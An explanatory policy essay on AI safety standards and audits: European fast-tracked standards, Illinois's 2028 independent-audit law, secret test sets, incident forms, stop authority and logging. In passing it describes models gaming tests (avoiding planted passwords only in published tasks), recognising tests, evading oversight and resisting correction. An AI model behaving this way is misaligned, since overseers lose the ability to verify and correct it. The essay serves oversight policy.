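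To finish six delayed drafts sooner, CEN-CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip the final vote if national members approved it at the comment stage. Any comments would then wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). CEN-CENELEC might therefore publish a draft with a loophole that an expert had already noticed. It calls the measure exceptional and temporary.

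Secrecy makes compliance with any standard harder to check. Ziosi and colleagues report that assessors who see only a model's outputs miss risks that they might find with deeper access, such as to the training data or the model's internal workings. Developers worry, with some reason, that such access could lead to theft. Assessors also keep their test questions secret, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to answer them.

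Other laboratories can repeat a standard test only if they know its contents, but once those are public, they can end up in the next model's training data. The model might then learn to leave planted passwords alone in the 500 published tasks and still use the ones it finds elsewhere. School examiners deal with this problem by publishing the syllabus and writing new questions every year. A standards committee could similarly specify how to build and score the tasks and let testers write them, though results from different years would be harder to compare.

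A weak test in a harmonised European standard could do more harm than no test. A provider that passed would gain the presumption of conformity, and companies would have less reason to pay for a better test.

### Audits from 2028

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require developers that build the largest AI models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, whether or not standards committees have finished their work. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the state passed the law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state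 rules for AI developers.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a possible move from disclosure to verification, which is partly right. The auditor has to report whether the developer substantially complied with the law's section on safety frameworks. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, so a developer that promised little could pass easily. But the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real power. The framework also has to cover risks from internal use, such as a model getting around oversight.

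The Illinois General Assembly dealt with some of the problems of early audits. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, so it can't hide a bad one. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Ziosi and colleagues mention a stronger arrangement, in which a regulator assigns auditors from a list and rotates them.

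The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits are a reasonable way to protect a model's design, but they could make it hard to compare this year's logs with last year's.

The law creates demand for standards by requiring developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, and auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase comes from financial auditing, where accountants have had generations to agree on its meaning, but there is no agreed way to audit safeguards against loss of control. If P3395 takes as long as 7009 did, auditors will have completed at least two rounds of reports before it is published, and their own checklists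 may have become the standard in practice.

### What a committee could write now

Committees could standardise several parts of the subject without waiting for researchers to agree.

| Part | What a standard could require | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | One form, with agreed categories and fields | How likely a minor incident is to become a catastrophe |
| Authority to stop a system | A named person on duty, a time limit and regular drills | Whether the system would resist |
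| Records | Logs of actions, access and stop commands, kept out of the system's reach | Whether the model's written reasoning shows what it will do |
| Audit access | Defined levels of access, with the level stated in the report | How much access is enough |

Incident reports are probably the easiest to standardize. Ziosi and colleagues found that existing databases use incompatible fields, so researchers can't easily combine them or look for patterns. Deadlines also differ, with Illinois allowing 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger, and California allowing 15 days. A shared form wouldn't change the deadlines, but a developer could fill it in once and send it to every authority. The form should also cover events that harmed nobody, because reports of these are the only data on how often agents evade restrictions.

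Who has the authority to stop a system is largely an organisational question. Many frontier frameworks don't specify who can veto a decision to continue. A standard could require a named person with that authority, a deputy and a maximum delay for stopping the system. An auditor could check this outside working hours by asking the person on duty to stop a test agent and timing how long it takes.

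Committees writing record-keeping requirements can build on the European logging draft, whose definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't happen. If a carer says "stop" and the robot keeps moving, a provider could log the missing stop as an event. Where harm could be irreversible, providers would have to keep the logs until people could identify the harm and trace its cause. That might take years, and the privacy specialist who wanted the coding agent's logs deleted within days would have good reason to object.

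Most of these projects leave out gradual delegation, but it might be easier to standardise than that suggests. Once a year, a hospital could have its clinicians read a set of scans without AI and compare the results with the year before. This would meet most of the requirements for a standard, since the task is well defined, another hospital could repeat it, and an outside examiner could mark it. The hospital would still have to decide how large a decline is acceptable.

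Nobody can yet write a reliable test of whether a capable model would resist correction when it expected to succeed, because the model might recognise the test. A standards committee also cannot decide how much risk of permanent loss of control is acceptable, because that is a political question. Even if a parliament set a numerical limit, no laboratory could show that a model met it.

Some tests, such as the one with planted passwords, fall in between. They give some evidence about a model's behaviour, but developers may soon learn how to pass them. These tests would suit the IEEE's trial-use standards, which expire within three years, so the committee would have to decide whether each test still worked.
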